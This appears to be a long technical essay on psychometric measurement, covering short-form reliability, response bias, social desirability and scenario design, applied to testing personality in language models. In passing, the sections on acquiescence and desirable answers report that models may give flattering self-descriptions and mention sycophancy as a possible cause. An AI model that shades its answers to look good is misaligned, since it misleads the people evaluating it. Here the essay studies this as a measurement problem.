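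Using items from both ends of the trait also lowers alpha because of wording effects. Widaman and colleagues analysed how 6,753 participants in an American survey answered six self-esteem items. The four positively worded items formed one factor and the two negatively worded, reverse-keyed items formed another, and the factors correlated at only .61. Alpha was just over .83, but omega was .88 when calculated to allow for the two factors. When a scale has one item of each kind, any such wording effect reduces the correlation between the two items, which is the only correlation alpha can use.

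But low alpha can also mean that the items are poor, and Gosling's defence could excuse almost any bad two-item scale. If the trait accounted for 30% of the variance in two vaguely worded items and error for the other 70%, they would also correlate at .30 and have an alpha of .46. Retest correlations would distinguish this pair from the broad one, because the vague pair's would be about .46 instead of .77. Better wording would help the vague pair, while the broad pair mainly needs more items.

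By this test, the TIPI agreeableness scale looks broad rather than carelessly built, because its retest correlation is far above its alpha. Openness is more doubtful because it has the lowest retest correlation of the five scales and one of its items overlaps with extraversion. A high retest correlation isn't enough to validate a scale, because a stable habit of agreeing with everything would also produce one. The scale must also correlate as expected with external criteria. Widaman and colleagues note that scales with reliabilities of only .45 to .50 occasionally do so surprisingly well.

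### Comparing a short form with its full form

Developers often support a short form by reporting a high correlation with the full form. If both scores come from the same set of answers, the correlation is too high, because the full form includes the short form's items. An error in the answer to one of these shared items raises or lowers both scores together.

In the running example, the two items and the full set of eight correlate at .79 when the tester scores both from one administration. If the errors were independent, the correlation would be √(.50 × .80) = .63. The first figure is higher because the two items are also among the eight, so both scores contain the same errors. Even if all eight items were unrelated to one another, the sum of any two would correlate at √(2/8) = .50 with the total.

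The best remedy is to give the short form on its own, on a different occasion from the full form. This also shows how the items work without the others around them. When only one set of answers exists, the tester can subtract the shared error:

$$r_{corrected} = r_{SL} - \frac{s_S}{s_L}(1 - \rho_S)$$

Here *r*<sub>SL</sub> is the inflated correlation, *s*<sub>S</sub> and *s*<sub>L</sub> are the standard deviations of the short and long total scores, and ρ<sub>S</sub> is the short form's reliability. In the example, the ratio of the standard deviations is .316, so the corrected correlation is .79 − .316 × .50 = .63, the highest value these two reliabilities allow. A corrected value well below .63 would suggest that the short form no longer measures part of the trait.

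Giving the short battery on a separate occasion removes errors such as a misread word, but the repeated items still share whatever is peculiar to them. This matters more for language models, whose average answers to an identical question hardly change between sets of runs, so a second run would remove very little of the overlap. A better check is to correlate the short battery with the scenarios its builder left out.

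Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000), in *On the Sins of Short-Form Development*, argue that developers have been too optimistic about how much of a full form's validity carries over to its short form, and too lax about testing it. They list two general and nine specific errors in short-form development, along with steps for avoiding them. Some earlier reviewers had opposed short forms altogether, but Smith and colleagues instead want them to meet a high standard of validity.

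Some of this concern comes from the common ways of choosing items. Widaman and colleagues object to keeping the items that correlate most strongly with one another, with the total score or with the underlying factor. Each of these methods can narrow the test's content, and the items that look best in one sample may do so partly by chance. Picking the most obvious items depends on one researcher's judgment, and picking at random can leave out good items. Widaman and colleagues prefer to choose a subset that preserves the full form's mean, variance and correlations with a set of outside measures. This emphasizes validity, though the builder should still check the subset on new respondents.

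Evidence from practice favours short forms more than the formulas do. Burisch's nine-item depression scale matched peer ratings slightly better than the 50-item one did. If the full scale's reliability was .95 (an assumed figure), nine average items would have a reliability of about .77, and their correlation with peer ratings should have been .46, down from the full scale's .51. The nine items may have been better than average, or the difference may be chance. Gosling and colleagues reasonably conclude that longer scales don't always keep their theoretical advantage in practice, though one comparison can't show how often they lose it.

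### Groups, control variables and screening

Short forms work best for comparing groups, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. Schimmack compared sex differences on a Big Five scale with three items per trait to those on the full Big Five Inventory. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism by 0.48 standard deviations on the short scale and 0.45 on the full one. The differences were 0.18 and 0.20 for agreeableness, and 0.12 and 0.14 for conscientiousness. The largest discrepancies between the two scales, on extraversion and openness, were only 0.07.

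Both scales may understate some of these differences. Schimmack estimated the gap in neuroticism at 0.64 with a latent-variable model. For this purpose, shortening the full scale to three items changed the estimate much less than using scale scores instead of a latent-variable model.

Researchers also use short forms as control variables, to check that a result isn't due to personality. Gosling and colleagues recommend the TIPI partly for studies where personality "is not the primary topic of interest", which would include many studies that only control for it. Using a short form this way is riskier than it appears, because an unreliable control removes only part of the trait's influence.

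Suppose conscientiousness correlates at .30 with job performance, and a researcher proposes a new trait, "work spirit", that correlates at .50 with conscientiousness and has no effect of its own on performance. (The trait and the numbers are invented.) Work spirit will then correlate at .15 with performance, purely through conscientiousness. Controlling for a perfect measure of conscientiousness would reduce this correlation to zero. Controlling for a longer test with a reliability of .80 leaves a partial correlation of .03, and controlling for a shorter test with a reliability of .50 leaves .08. In a sample of 1,000 people, the researcher would find a significant effect of work spirit about 20% of the time with the longer test and 74% of the time with the shorter one, when the false-positive rate should be 5%.

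A 2012 study of 437 employees and 355 college students found that very short Big Five scales, especially single items, led to substantial underestimates of how much personality matters for important behaviours. This made new constructs look more useful than they were. The study concluded that such scales can increase both false positives and missed effects. A latent-variable model can reduce the bias if the items are good enough to estimate the error. Without one, a two-item control is enough to show that groups are roughly similar in personality, but not to rule out personality as an explanation.

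When a short form is used for screening, the cut-off has to be lenient. With a reliability of .50, about half of the people whose true score is exactly one standard deviation above the mean will fall below a cut-off set at that point. If everyone who scores above the mean goes on to the full test, the screen misses only about 8% of people with that true score, but roughly half of all respondents have to take the longer test.

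### Judging a single respondent

With one respondent, there is no group over which errors can cancel. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a respondent's observed score and the average they would get over endless repetitions:

$$SE = s\sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. The error is 0.45 standard deviations for the eight-item scale and 0.71 for the two-item version. An approximate 95% interval extends almost twice the error on either side of the score, or about 1.4 standard deviations each way for the two-item version.

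With the students' standard deviation of 1.45 and the retest correlation of .77, a TIPI extraversion score has a standard error of measurement of 0.70 points. For the respondent who scored 5.5 on the seven-point scale, the 95% interval runs from 4.1 to 6.9. That range includes the students' average of 4.44, so we can't be confident that this person is more extraverted than average.

Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007), in *On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales*, examined how errors like these affect decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. They simulated tests with known properties, so they knew which side of the cut-off each person belonged on. They calculated how many people the test would classify correctly in at least a chosen proportion of repetitions, such as 90%. They varied test length, the cut-off, item quality and the number of answer options.

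Emons and colleagues found that short tests (at most 15 items) classified no more than half of a group consistently. Tests with 20 or 40 items did much better, while using five answer options instead of two made little difference. The people classified inconsistently were those near the cut-off. Emons and colleagues accept that some patients can't manage a long test, and recommend combining a short one with other information when the stakes are high.

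A simplified calculation gives similar results, assuming normally distributed scores and errors and a cut-off at the mean. With a reliability of .50, only 20% of people are far enough from the cut-off for the test to classify them correctly at least nine times out of ten. This rises to 52% with a reliability of .80, 67% with .90 and 77% with .95. This is why Widaman and colleagues accept .70 to .80 for research but cite a convention of at least .90, and preferably .95, for assessing individuals. Sijtsma also warns that decisions based on short tests can be poor even when the tests are reliable by ordinary standards.

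Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma (2012) point out in *Test Length and Decision Quality in Personnel Selection* that employers still want stand-alone selection tests of 5 to 15 items.

Measuring change in one person is even harder, because both scores contain error. If the errors are independent, the error of the difference is √2 times that of a single score. A client's score would have to change by about 1.2 standard deviations on the eight-item scale, or 2.0 on the two-item version, before a therapist could rule out chance at the 5% level. *Assessing individual change using short tests and questionnaires* (Kruyen, Emons and Sijtsma, 2014) confirmed in simulations that shorter tests make wrong conclusions about change in individual clients more likely.

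The developer comparing 40 checkpoints is in this position, since each checkpoint is a single respondent. Repeated runs are of limited help. Suppose that in each item, a third of the variance between models comes from the trait, half from peculiarities of the item, and a sixth from random variation between runs (again, invented shares). Two items would then have a reliability of .50 with one run each and only .57 with thirty. Averaging over runs removes the random variation but not the peculiarities of the items, so the developer needs more scenarios to improve the ranking. Some of those peculiarities will cancel out when two checkpoints of the same model answer the same items, so a short battery may be better at detecting that a model has changed than at showing how it ranks among unrelated models.

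## What human inventories measure when language models answer them

Shortening a test only makes sense if the full version measures something in the respondents who will take it. Decades of research support the Big Five inventories for people, but the evidence for language models is recent and mixed. A single model playing many different characters gives answers about as consistent as people's. However, when testers compare models as their developers supply them, most of the differences come from how each model uses the response scale.

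### One model playing many people

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues made the most thorough case for giving human inventories to models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), published in peer-reviewed form as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025). They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, all now several generations old. Each model answered the 300-item IPIP-NEO (a public-domain counterpart of the NEO-PI-R), the 44-item BFI, and 11 scales for related things such as aggression, mood and creativity.

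A single set of answers from one model can't produce a correlation, so the researchers varied the prompts. They combined 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response scale. The self-descriptions contained everyday facts, such as a liking for remodelling homes. The model answered all 419 items, one per prompt, under each of the 1,250 combinations, and each combination was treated as one simulated person.

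Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, made scores much more consistent. The base model PaLM 62B had alphas between −.55 and .67, while its instruction-tuned version had reliabilities in the mid to high .90s. The tuned model's IPIP-NEO and BFI scores correlated at .87 on average, compared with .05 for the base model. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones generally did better, and GPT-4o reached .90. Scores also correlated with related scales roughly as they do in people. In the largest PaLM model, for instance, conscientiousness correlated at .74 with valuing achievement.

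The researchers then tried to change the scores by adding trait adjectives to the prompt at nine levels of intensity, so that the simulated person was, for example, "extremely" talkative or only "a bit" talkative. In the largest PaLM model, the median score moved by an average of 3.67 out of a possible 4 points between the lowest and highest levels. The same prompts also affected what the models wrote. When four of the models wrote social media posts in character, questionnaire scores correlated at .67 on average with a program's personality ratings of the posts, compared with .38 for people.

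As with the shy librarian, we can't compare models by how consistently they play a character. The correlation of .67 is also partly a result of the study's design, because the prompt asking for an extremely talkative person came before both the questionnaire and the posts. A model that follows instructions well will produce a high correlation even if it has no tendencies of its own.

Reliability also rises when respondents differ more on the trait. In an invented example, personas spread a model's scores with a variance of 1.44, and error adds 0.36, so reliability is 1.44/1.80 = .80. If different models without personas have a variance of only 0.04, with the same items and error, reliability is .04/.40 = .10. A tester therefore can't apply a reliability figure from personas to default models.

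Even when models play personas, their inventory scores may be only weakly linked to behaviour outside the original task. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports BFI alphas that averaged between .79 and .86 across models playing personas, but the scores correlated at only about .06 with what the models did.

### The TIPI and the BFI-10

Short forms have been studied much less. Bhandari and colleagues gave the TIPI to five models without personas. On its seven-point scale, all five scored between 5.3 and 6.6 on agreeableness and between 5.9 and 6.7 on conscientiousness. The researchers concluded that models have distinct personality profiles, but the study's neuroticism averages show how much a profile depends on the test.

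| Model | BFI (1–5) | Mini-IPIP (1–5) | 60-item IPIP-NEO (1–5) | TIPI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Llama 3.1 ties for the highest neuroticism score on the BFI and has the lowest on the TIPI. Across the five models, neuroticism scores on the TIPI correlate at .95 with those on the Mini-IPIP and at −.70 with those on the BFI. Among the students, TIPI and BFI neuroticism scores correlated at .81. Five models are far too few to estimate a correlation, and a mistake in scoring one of the tests could also explain the pattern. But anyone who used only one of these two tests would have reported a ranking with confidence, and the BFI ranking would have been nearly the opposite of the TIPI ranking.

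de Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, used the BFI-10 quite differently. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, an occupation and three brief descriptions. A later version of GPT-4 then filled in the questionnaire for each person ten times, with the items in random order. The ten items separated cleanly into the five expected traits. Average answers to the items correlated at .93 with those of a human sample, although GPT-4's were more extreme. "Does a thorough job" averaged 4.89 out of 5.

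The relationships between traits were less realistic. Extraversion correlated at −.26 with conscientiousness (the published figure for people is .21) and at .50 with psychopathy, which is almost unrelated to extraversion in people. The correlations also changed when the researchers asked for more realistic personas or for characters like those in films. This would be expected if GPT-4 was inferring answers from stereotypes. For example, an invented designer who always carries a sketchbook will get a low rating on "has few artistic interests". The study therefore measures how GPT-4 describes imaginary people. The BFI-10 worked well for this, but that is no evidence that it can measure GPT-4 itself.

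### Models without personas

The developer with 40 checkpoints wants to know what the model is like for users, under its normal system prompt. *Personality Without Persons* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of differences between models, covering 244 models from 49 families.

They first compared the content validity of five Big Five inventories. The original items did not describe language models well enough to be valid, but items adapted for models did. This fits the answers in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, where Yu Shao and colleagues gave seven questionnaires to nine commercial models and allowed "N/A" as an answer. Even after up to five attempts, 13% of the items had no usable answer. Models more readily answer items that have an obvious right answer. The share with no usable answer was below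 4% for scales about dominance and cruelty, but 27% for one Big Five inventory's emotional stability scale.

Missing answers are a bigger problem for short forms. Shao and colleagues averaged only the items a model answered. On a two-item TIPI scale, averaging this way would sometimes leave only one item, and the score would lose its protection against response bias.

Zierahn and colleagues gave the best of the five inventories to all 244 models. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. If a single answer also had a reliability of .03, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of .06 for two items, .24 for ten and .65 for 60. This illustration is rough, because the other 97% need not all be error, but it suggests that a long inventory might still rank models moderately well when one as short as the TIPI would be almost useless.

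The five traits did not stay separate either. Four of them correlated with one another at .92 or higher, while different BFI scales correlated at about .20 in the students' data. A tester who reports five scores for a model may therefore have measured only two things. An earlier workshop paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), compared models' responses with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the responses fully met none.

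The results from Shao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found differences between models on 19 of 20 dimensions, and a program could identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers about 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But the program had 157 individual answers, as well as the pattern of missing ones. The missing answers alone were enough to identify the model at least 67% of the time. A model can have a recognisable way of filling in questionnaires without differing much from other models on any trait. Because the five runs per model were nearly identical, even a tiny difference between two models would be statistically significant.

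### Separating a trait from a response bias

A respondent can produce a recognisable set of answers by favouring one end of the scale. Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in people. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, gives an early example from models, which often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted.

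Meyer and colleagues worked out how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They write the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and *b* is the response bias. The key *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is random error. A higher trait level raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a positive bias raises both. If F is the respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reversal, the estimates are

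$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F - R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

Suppose, for example, that two models answer the TIPI's two extraversion items, where the midpoint is 4. The first answers 6 to both "Extraverted, enthusiastic" and "Reserved, quiet", so its trait estimate is 4 + (6 − 6)/2 = 4 and its bias is (6 + 6)/2 − 4 = +2. The second answers 6 and 2, so its trait estimate is 4 + (6 − 2)/2 = 6 and its bias is 0. On the forward-keyed item alone, both models would score 6 and look equally outgoing.

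The trait estimate is the same as the ordinary TIPI score. The tester can calculate the bias estimate from the same two answers and should report it.

The correction is less exact near the ends of the scale. A model with a trait level of 6 and a bias of +2 would answer 8 to the forward-keyed item, but the scale stops at 7, so it answers 7. Its answer to the reverse-keyed item would be 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. From 7 and 4, the tester would estimate a trait level of 5.5 and a bias of 1.5, both too low.

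### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open-weight models and 10 proprietary ones, presenting each item in a separate conversation. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people. Each of the inventory's five scales has nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

They then correlated respondents' averages on the forward-keyed items with their raw averages on the reverse-keyed ones. The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with "I worry about things" will agree less with "I keep my cool". It will be positive if they differ mainly in response bias, which leads some respondents to agree more with both.

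| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | −.69 |
| Neuroticism | +.68 | −.82 |

If there are enough items for random error to average out, the bias's share of the variance is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation above. For neuroticism, this share is (1 + .68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − .82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% between people.

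These percentages are shares of the variance due to trait and bias together, so they would be high if models were strongly biased or if their trait levels barely differed. Both seem to be true here. Most of the models' trait estimates are near the middle of the scale, which agrees with the small differences that Zierahn and colleagues found.

This also explains why the study by Serapio-García and colleagues reached such a different conclusion with essentially the same 300-item inventory. On a balanced scale, a response bias lowers alpha, so bias can't explain the study's high alphas. The prompts gave the simulated people different characters, so they really did differ in the traits. Without those prompts, the trait differences mostly disappear, and the biases account for most of the variation that remains.

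Five of the 56 models gave the same answer to every item. Without them, the correlations fall to between .55 and .74. Some models lean towards the bottom of the scale, so the bias is not simply a tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that it comes from sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but they have no other explanation.

More capable models show less bias. Among the open-weight models, the bias declined slightly with size, but not significantly on any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median bias matched that of individual people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. However, a single person's estimate includes much random error. Averaged over the personality and risk tests that have both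 kinds of item, the mean absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average human profile.

The sample limits how far these results apply to the best current models. It includes only ten proprietary models, too few for a separate analysis, and half of the open-weight ones have 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by today's standards. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer. They think sampling would change little, which is plausible given the size of the effects, but they didn't test it. Their equation also leaves out other response habits, such as a preference for the extremes or the midpoint. A leading model will probably show less bias than the headline percentages, and a developer can check by computing the estimate for that model.

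### How selecting for alpha selects for bias

Meyer and colleagues also examined apparent reliability, adding 24 scales and tasks on risk-taking. Some had only forward-keyed items, and others had a balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items. Across all 29 tests, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items (calculated after reverse-scoring) at −.95 in language models and −.41 in people.

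In tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at .61 on average, and alpha was between .85 and .96. Most researchers would take this as strong evidence of a trait. In the balanced tests, the average correlation was close to zero, and alpha fell as low as −.52. The pattern held in ten set-ups that varied the context, the order of the response options and how the researchers read off the answers.

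The response equation shows why. Let *t* be the share of an item's variance that comes from the trait and *b* the share that comes from bias. After the scorer reverses the reverse-keyed items, two items with the same key correlate at *t* + *b*, because both influences push them the same way. Two items with opposite keys correlate at *t* − *b*. In a long scale where a share *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation is therefore about

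$$\bar r \approx t + b\,(1 - 2p)^2$$

Suppose the trait accounts for 10% of the variance between models in each item, bias for 50% and error for 40%. These shares are invented, but they make bias 83% of the combined trait and bias variance, which is within the range Meyer and colleagues found. The average correlation between items is then .60 when all items are forward-keyed, .18 when 30% are reverse-keyed, and .10 when half are. The table shows the effect on scales of different lengths.

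| Items | Keying | Alpha | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All forward | .75 | .35 |
| 2 | Balanced | −1.33 | .58 |
| 4 | All forward | .86 | .38 |
| 4 | Balanced | −.33 | .71 |
| 10 | All forward | .94 | .40 |
| 10 | Balanced | .32 | .85 |

A test builder who chose items by alpha would always pick the forward-keyed scale, even though it measures the trait less well than the balanced scale at every length. Making the forward-keyed scale longer hardly helps, because the extra items repeat the same bias. The balanced scale improves a great deal with length, because its bias cancels out and the remaining error averages away as items are added.

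This makes the usual ways of shortening an inventory riskier for models than for people. Keeping the items that correlate most strongly with one another narrows the content of a human test. With models, it also tends to remove the items keyed in the less common direction, until the short form mainly measures the bias. This can happen even when the items come from a validated inventory, if they are selected without regard to keying.

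When a scale has unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as in the extra-short BFI-2, a habit of agreeing can also look like a personality. Meyer and colleagues scored the two kinds of items separately and found this kind of instability in real profiles, including those of leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4.

By this standard, the TIPI is better suited to models than many longer tests, because every trait has one item of each kind. But each trait estimate still rests on only two answers. In the example, the balanced pair's score correlates at only .58 with the trait, so two-thirds of its variance is error. The bias also doesn't cancel completely if it affects one item more than the other. A tester who wants to use a human inventory would do better with eight or ten balanced items per trait.

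The key also matters when the developer follows one model through training. Suppose the trait level stays at 5 on the seven-point scale while training adds a bias of +1 to every answer. The answer to the forward-keyed item rises from 5 to 6, and the developer might conclude that the model has become more outgoing. But the answer to the reverse-keyed item also rises, from 3 to 4. The balanced score is 4 + (5 − 3)/2 = 5 before training and 4 + (6 − 4)/2 = 5 after, so it correctly shows no change in the trait, while the bias estimate rises.

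Replacing statements with choices doesn't remove the problem. Some of the risk-taking tests asked the model to choose between two gambles, A and B. If B is always the riskier gamble, a model that prefers the label B will look like a risk-taker. The choice-based tests showed the same relationship between keying and apparent reliability as the questionnaires, and the bias was larger on the risk-taking tests as a whole than on the personality inventory. Multiple-choice scenarios for models therefore need to vary which label goes with the high-trait option. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the response scale on half of a test's items may be enough, which would avoid the need to write new reverse-keyed items, but they have not tried it.

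### Answers that make the model look good

Balanced keying does not correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. The flattering answer is 7 for "Dependable, self-disciplined" and 1 for "Disorganized, careless." A model that gives both has a trait estimate of 7 and a bias of 0, so in Meyer and colleagues' analysis, social desirability counts as part of the trait.

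Aadesh Salecha and colleagues reported in 2024 that models' Big Five answers moved towards the desirable end when the prompt included more of the questionnaire, which made it easier to recognise as a personality test. This is a reason to put each item in its own conversation. A batch of ten questions, the size Bhandari and colleagues used, could contain the entire TIPI.

Later work suggests that much of the effect comes from training. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning shifted Big Five scores towards the desirable end. Shao and colleagues tested nine commercial models, which generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, and their scores were closer together. If training pushes a model towards the desirable end of every scale, the traits will become hard to tell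 apart, which may be why four of them merged across the 244 models.

Developers train chatbots to be polite and careful, so a model that rates itself as dependable may be describing its behaviour accurately. The inventory can't settle this, because an accurate answer and a flattering one would get the same score. Either way, the inventory is little use for comparing models if most of them score near the top. Llama 3.1 scored 6.6 out of 7 for agreeableness on the TIPI, so a more agreeable model could have scored at most 0.4 higher.

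Test builders can reduce the problem by asking respondents to choose between two statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes such a test. The method starts from 98 public-domain Big Five statements, uses models to rate how desirable each one is, and pairs statements that have similar ratings but measure different traits. The test has 30 pairs, and each trait appears in 12 of them. For each pair, the respondent indicates which statement fits better and by how much.

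This format has its own drawbacks. Each answer compares two traits within one model, so a model that is high on every trait and one that is low on every trait can give identical answers. The tester needs a statistical model to recover scores that can be compared between respondents. A language model may also favour whichever statement comes first. A 30-pair inventory is three times as long as the TIPI.

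### Wording and format

A person who takes the BFI will give much the same answers whether the options are labelled 1 to 5 or A to E. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested whether this is true of 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas and wrote or collected five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona's description, the task instruction, the item, and the symbols for the response options. Combining these versions gives 625 prompts with the same intended meaning for each item and persona.

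For each prompt, they recorded how the model's probability was spread over the five options, then compared the spreads using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average number of scale points that probability has to move to turn one spread into the other. If the model puts all its probability on 4 under one prompt and splits it evenly between 3 and 4 under another, the distance is 0.5.

On the BFI, equivalent prompts gave results that differed by 0.50 to 1.05 scale points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols had more effect than rewording the item or the persona. This is a problem because researchers who worry about wording usually paraphrase the items, as Bhandari and colleagues did, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

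Schwager and colleagues also compared these effects with the effect of switching to a different persona, which is the only change that should affect the answers. As a hypothetical example, if the persona explains 20% of the variation in answers to an item and the four irrelevant parts together explain 30%, the irrelevant share of the explained variation is 30/50 = 60%. In the real data, this share exceeded 50% for many items, even in the 14-billion-parameter models, although the persona's influence grew with model size.

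That comparison is somewhat harsh. It sets four sources of irrelevant variation against one relevant source, and the five personas may have contained little information about the Big Five. The researchers also read the probabilities of the first possible answer, which don't always match what a model writes when it replies freely. All 13 models are also small. The result is a serious warning for anyone testing a small open-weight model and a reason to check a large one.

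Results for larger models are less alarming. When Shao and colleagues repeated their questionnaires with a differently worded prompt, GPT-5.4's scores changed relatively little, though some other models' scores changed more. The two rounds were about two months apart, so updates to the models could account for part of the change. A program trained on the models' English answers could identify them from their Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, but the change of language raised scores on particular traits for some models and lowered them for others. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across variations in items and prompts.

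A fixed prompt keeps the wording constant but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because models respond differently to the same format. In Schwager and colleagues' study, the Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and the Llama models to the option symbols. Qwen3-14B was also more sensitive to item wording than the smaller Qwen models were. Since models within one family can differ in this way, two checkpoints of one model might too, and a change in sensitivity to the format would then look like a change in the trait.

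To keep the average score from depending on one arbitrary choice of format, the developer could ask each item of a ten-item test once in each of 25 formats, made by combining five instructions with five sets of option symbols, instead of thirty times in the same format. For 40 checkpoints, this takes 10 × 25 × 40 = 10,000 answers, down from 12,000.

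## How to write and score behavioural scenarios

A developer who wants ten good scenarios needs to start with many more, because some will be badly written and others will get the same reply from every model.

### Situations that let a trait show

Scenario writers start by defining the trait as behaviour. "Extraversion" alone suggests few situations, but facets such as seeking company, speaking up and showing enthusiasm each suggest specific ones. For a chatbot, the writers must also decide whether to score its advice to users or its own conduct, because a model may advise a user to go to a party without being chatty itself, or the reverse.

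The situation has to be relevant to the trait, because a trait affects behaviour only when something in the situation allows it to. Psychologists call this idea trait activation. For example, a model can be assertive or timid when a user asks whether to complain about a colleague, but not when a user asks it to convert 40 miles into kilometres.

Even a relevant situation may leave only one sensible thing to do. Impulsive and cautious drivers both stop at a red light with a police car behind them. Psychologists call such a situation strong, and Meyer, Dalal and Hermida, in *A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences*, divide strength into four facets: clarity (how obvious the expected behaviour is), consistency (how well different cues agree about it), constraints (limits on what a person is free to do) and consequences (what depends on the choice). The stronger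 the situation, the less well a person's traits predict what they do.

The invented basil scenario is probably too strong. The user asks for exactly three bullet points, so any model that follows instructions well will write three and stop, however long-winded it usually is. "How should I store fresh basil?" would be a better item because it leaves the length open.

A developer's training can also make a situation strong for models. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) scored nine models on TRAIT, a large scenario test. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet both scored 0 out of 100 on psychopathy, so the psychopathy scenarios can't distinguish those two models. On openness, the nine models ranged from 49 to 75.

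### From questionnaire statements to scenarios

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes the STAR pipeline, which has unusually thorough human checks. It covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. The researchers collected 332 statements from published questionnaires and removed duplicates and filler questions, which left 260.

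They then reworded each statement as a tendency in giving advice. "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset with someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes. The rewording removes ambiguity about whose perspective the model should take. Suppose a user asks whether to help a friend study or get some sleep before an exam. Under the original statement, a model could take the user's perspective and recommend sleep, or take the friend's and recommend helping.

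Some statements, such as "I sweat when anxious" or "I can tell if people are lying", can't be turned into advice. A language model first sorted the statements, the researchers checked all 260 results by hand, and 155 statements were kept. Losing 40% of the statements could remove most of a facet, so a builder should compare the remaining statements with the trait's original definition.

Gemini 3 wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement, 2,480 in all. Each is a message of up to four sentences from a user who has to choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. The prompt required two plausible actions and no hint of a psychological test. It also specified whether people should favour the supporting action, favour the opposing one or be divided, so that the pool would contain both easy and hard choices.

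Three annotators then checked every scenario, either choosing the action that supported the statement or rejecting the item because it offered no real choice or both actions pointed the same way. Taubenfeld and colleagues kept the 2,262 scenarios that all three approved. To test whether the annotators were paying attention, the researchers attached the wrong statements to 100 scenarios. The rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%, and the mismatched items that passed happened to make sense.

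This is good evidence of content validity, but only the models' replies can show whether a model that chooses the empathetic action in one scenario tends to choose it in others.

For each scenario, ten more annotators chose the action they preferred. They came from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and Britain. (The abstract gives 23,000 as the number of scenarios, but that is roughly the number of the annotators' choices.) The researchers then collected 20 free-text replies to each scenario from each of 25 models. Another model judged which of the two actions each reply recommended. A model's score on a scenario is the share of its replies that recommend the action showing more of the trait.

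### When people disagree and models don't

If people are evenly divided over a scenario, more than one course of action is reasonable, at least for people. On these scenarios, a single model's 20 replies were much less divided. They agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average, where 50% would be an even split and 100% would be unanimity.

Different models also tended to agree. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different series and found that agreement never fell below 83%, however divided people were. Ten models choosing by coin toss would show about 62% agreement on average, since ten tosses rarely split exactly five and five.

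When a model's advice is consistent across runs, a test builder needs only a few runs to find out what it usually recommends. But a scenario that gets the same advice from every model can't help rank them. At 83% agreement across models, about eight models in ten give the same advice, so many of the scenarios could still be useful. A builder has to try them on several models to find out which ones, and can't rely on human disagreement as a guide.

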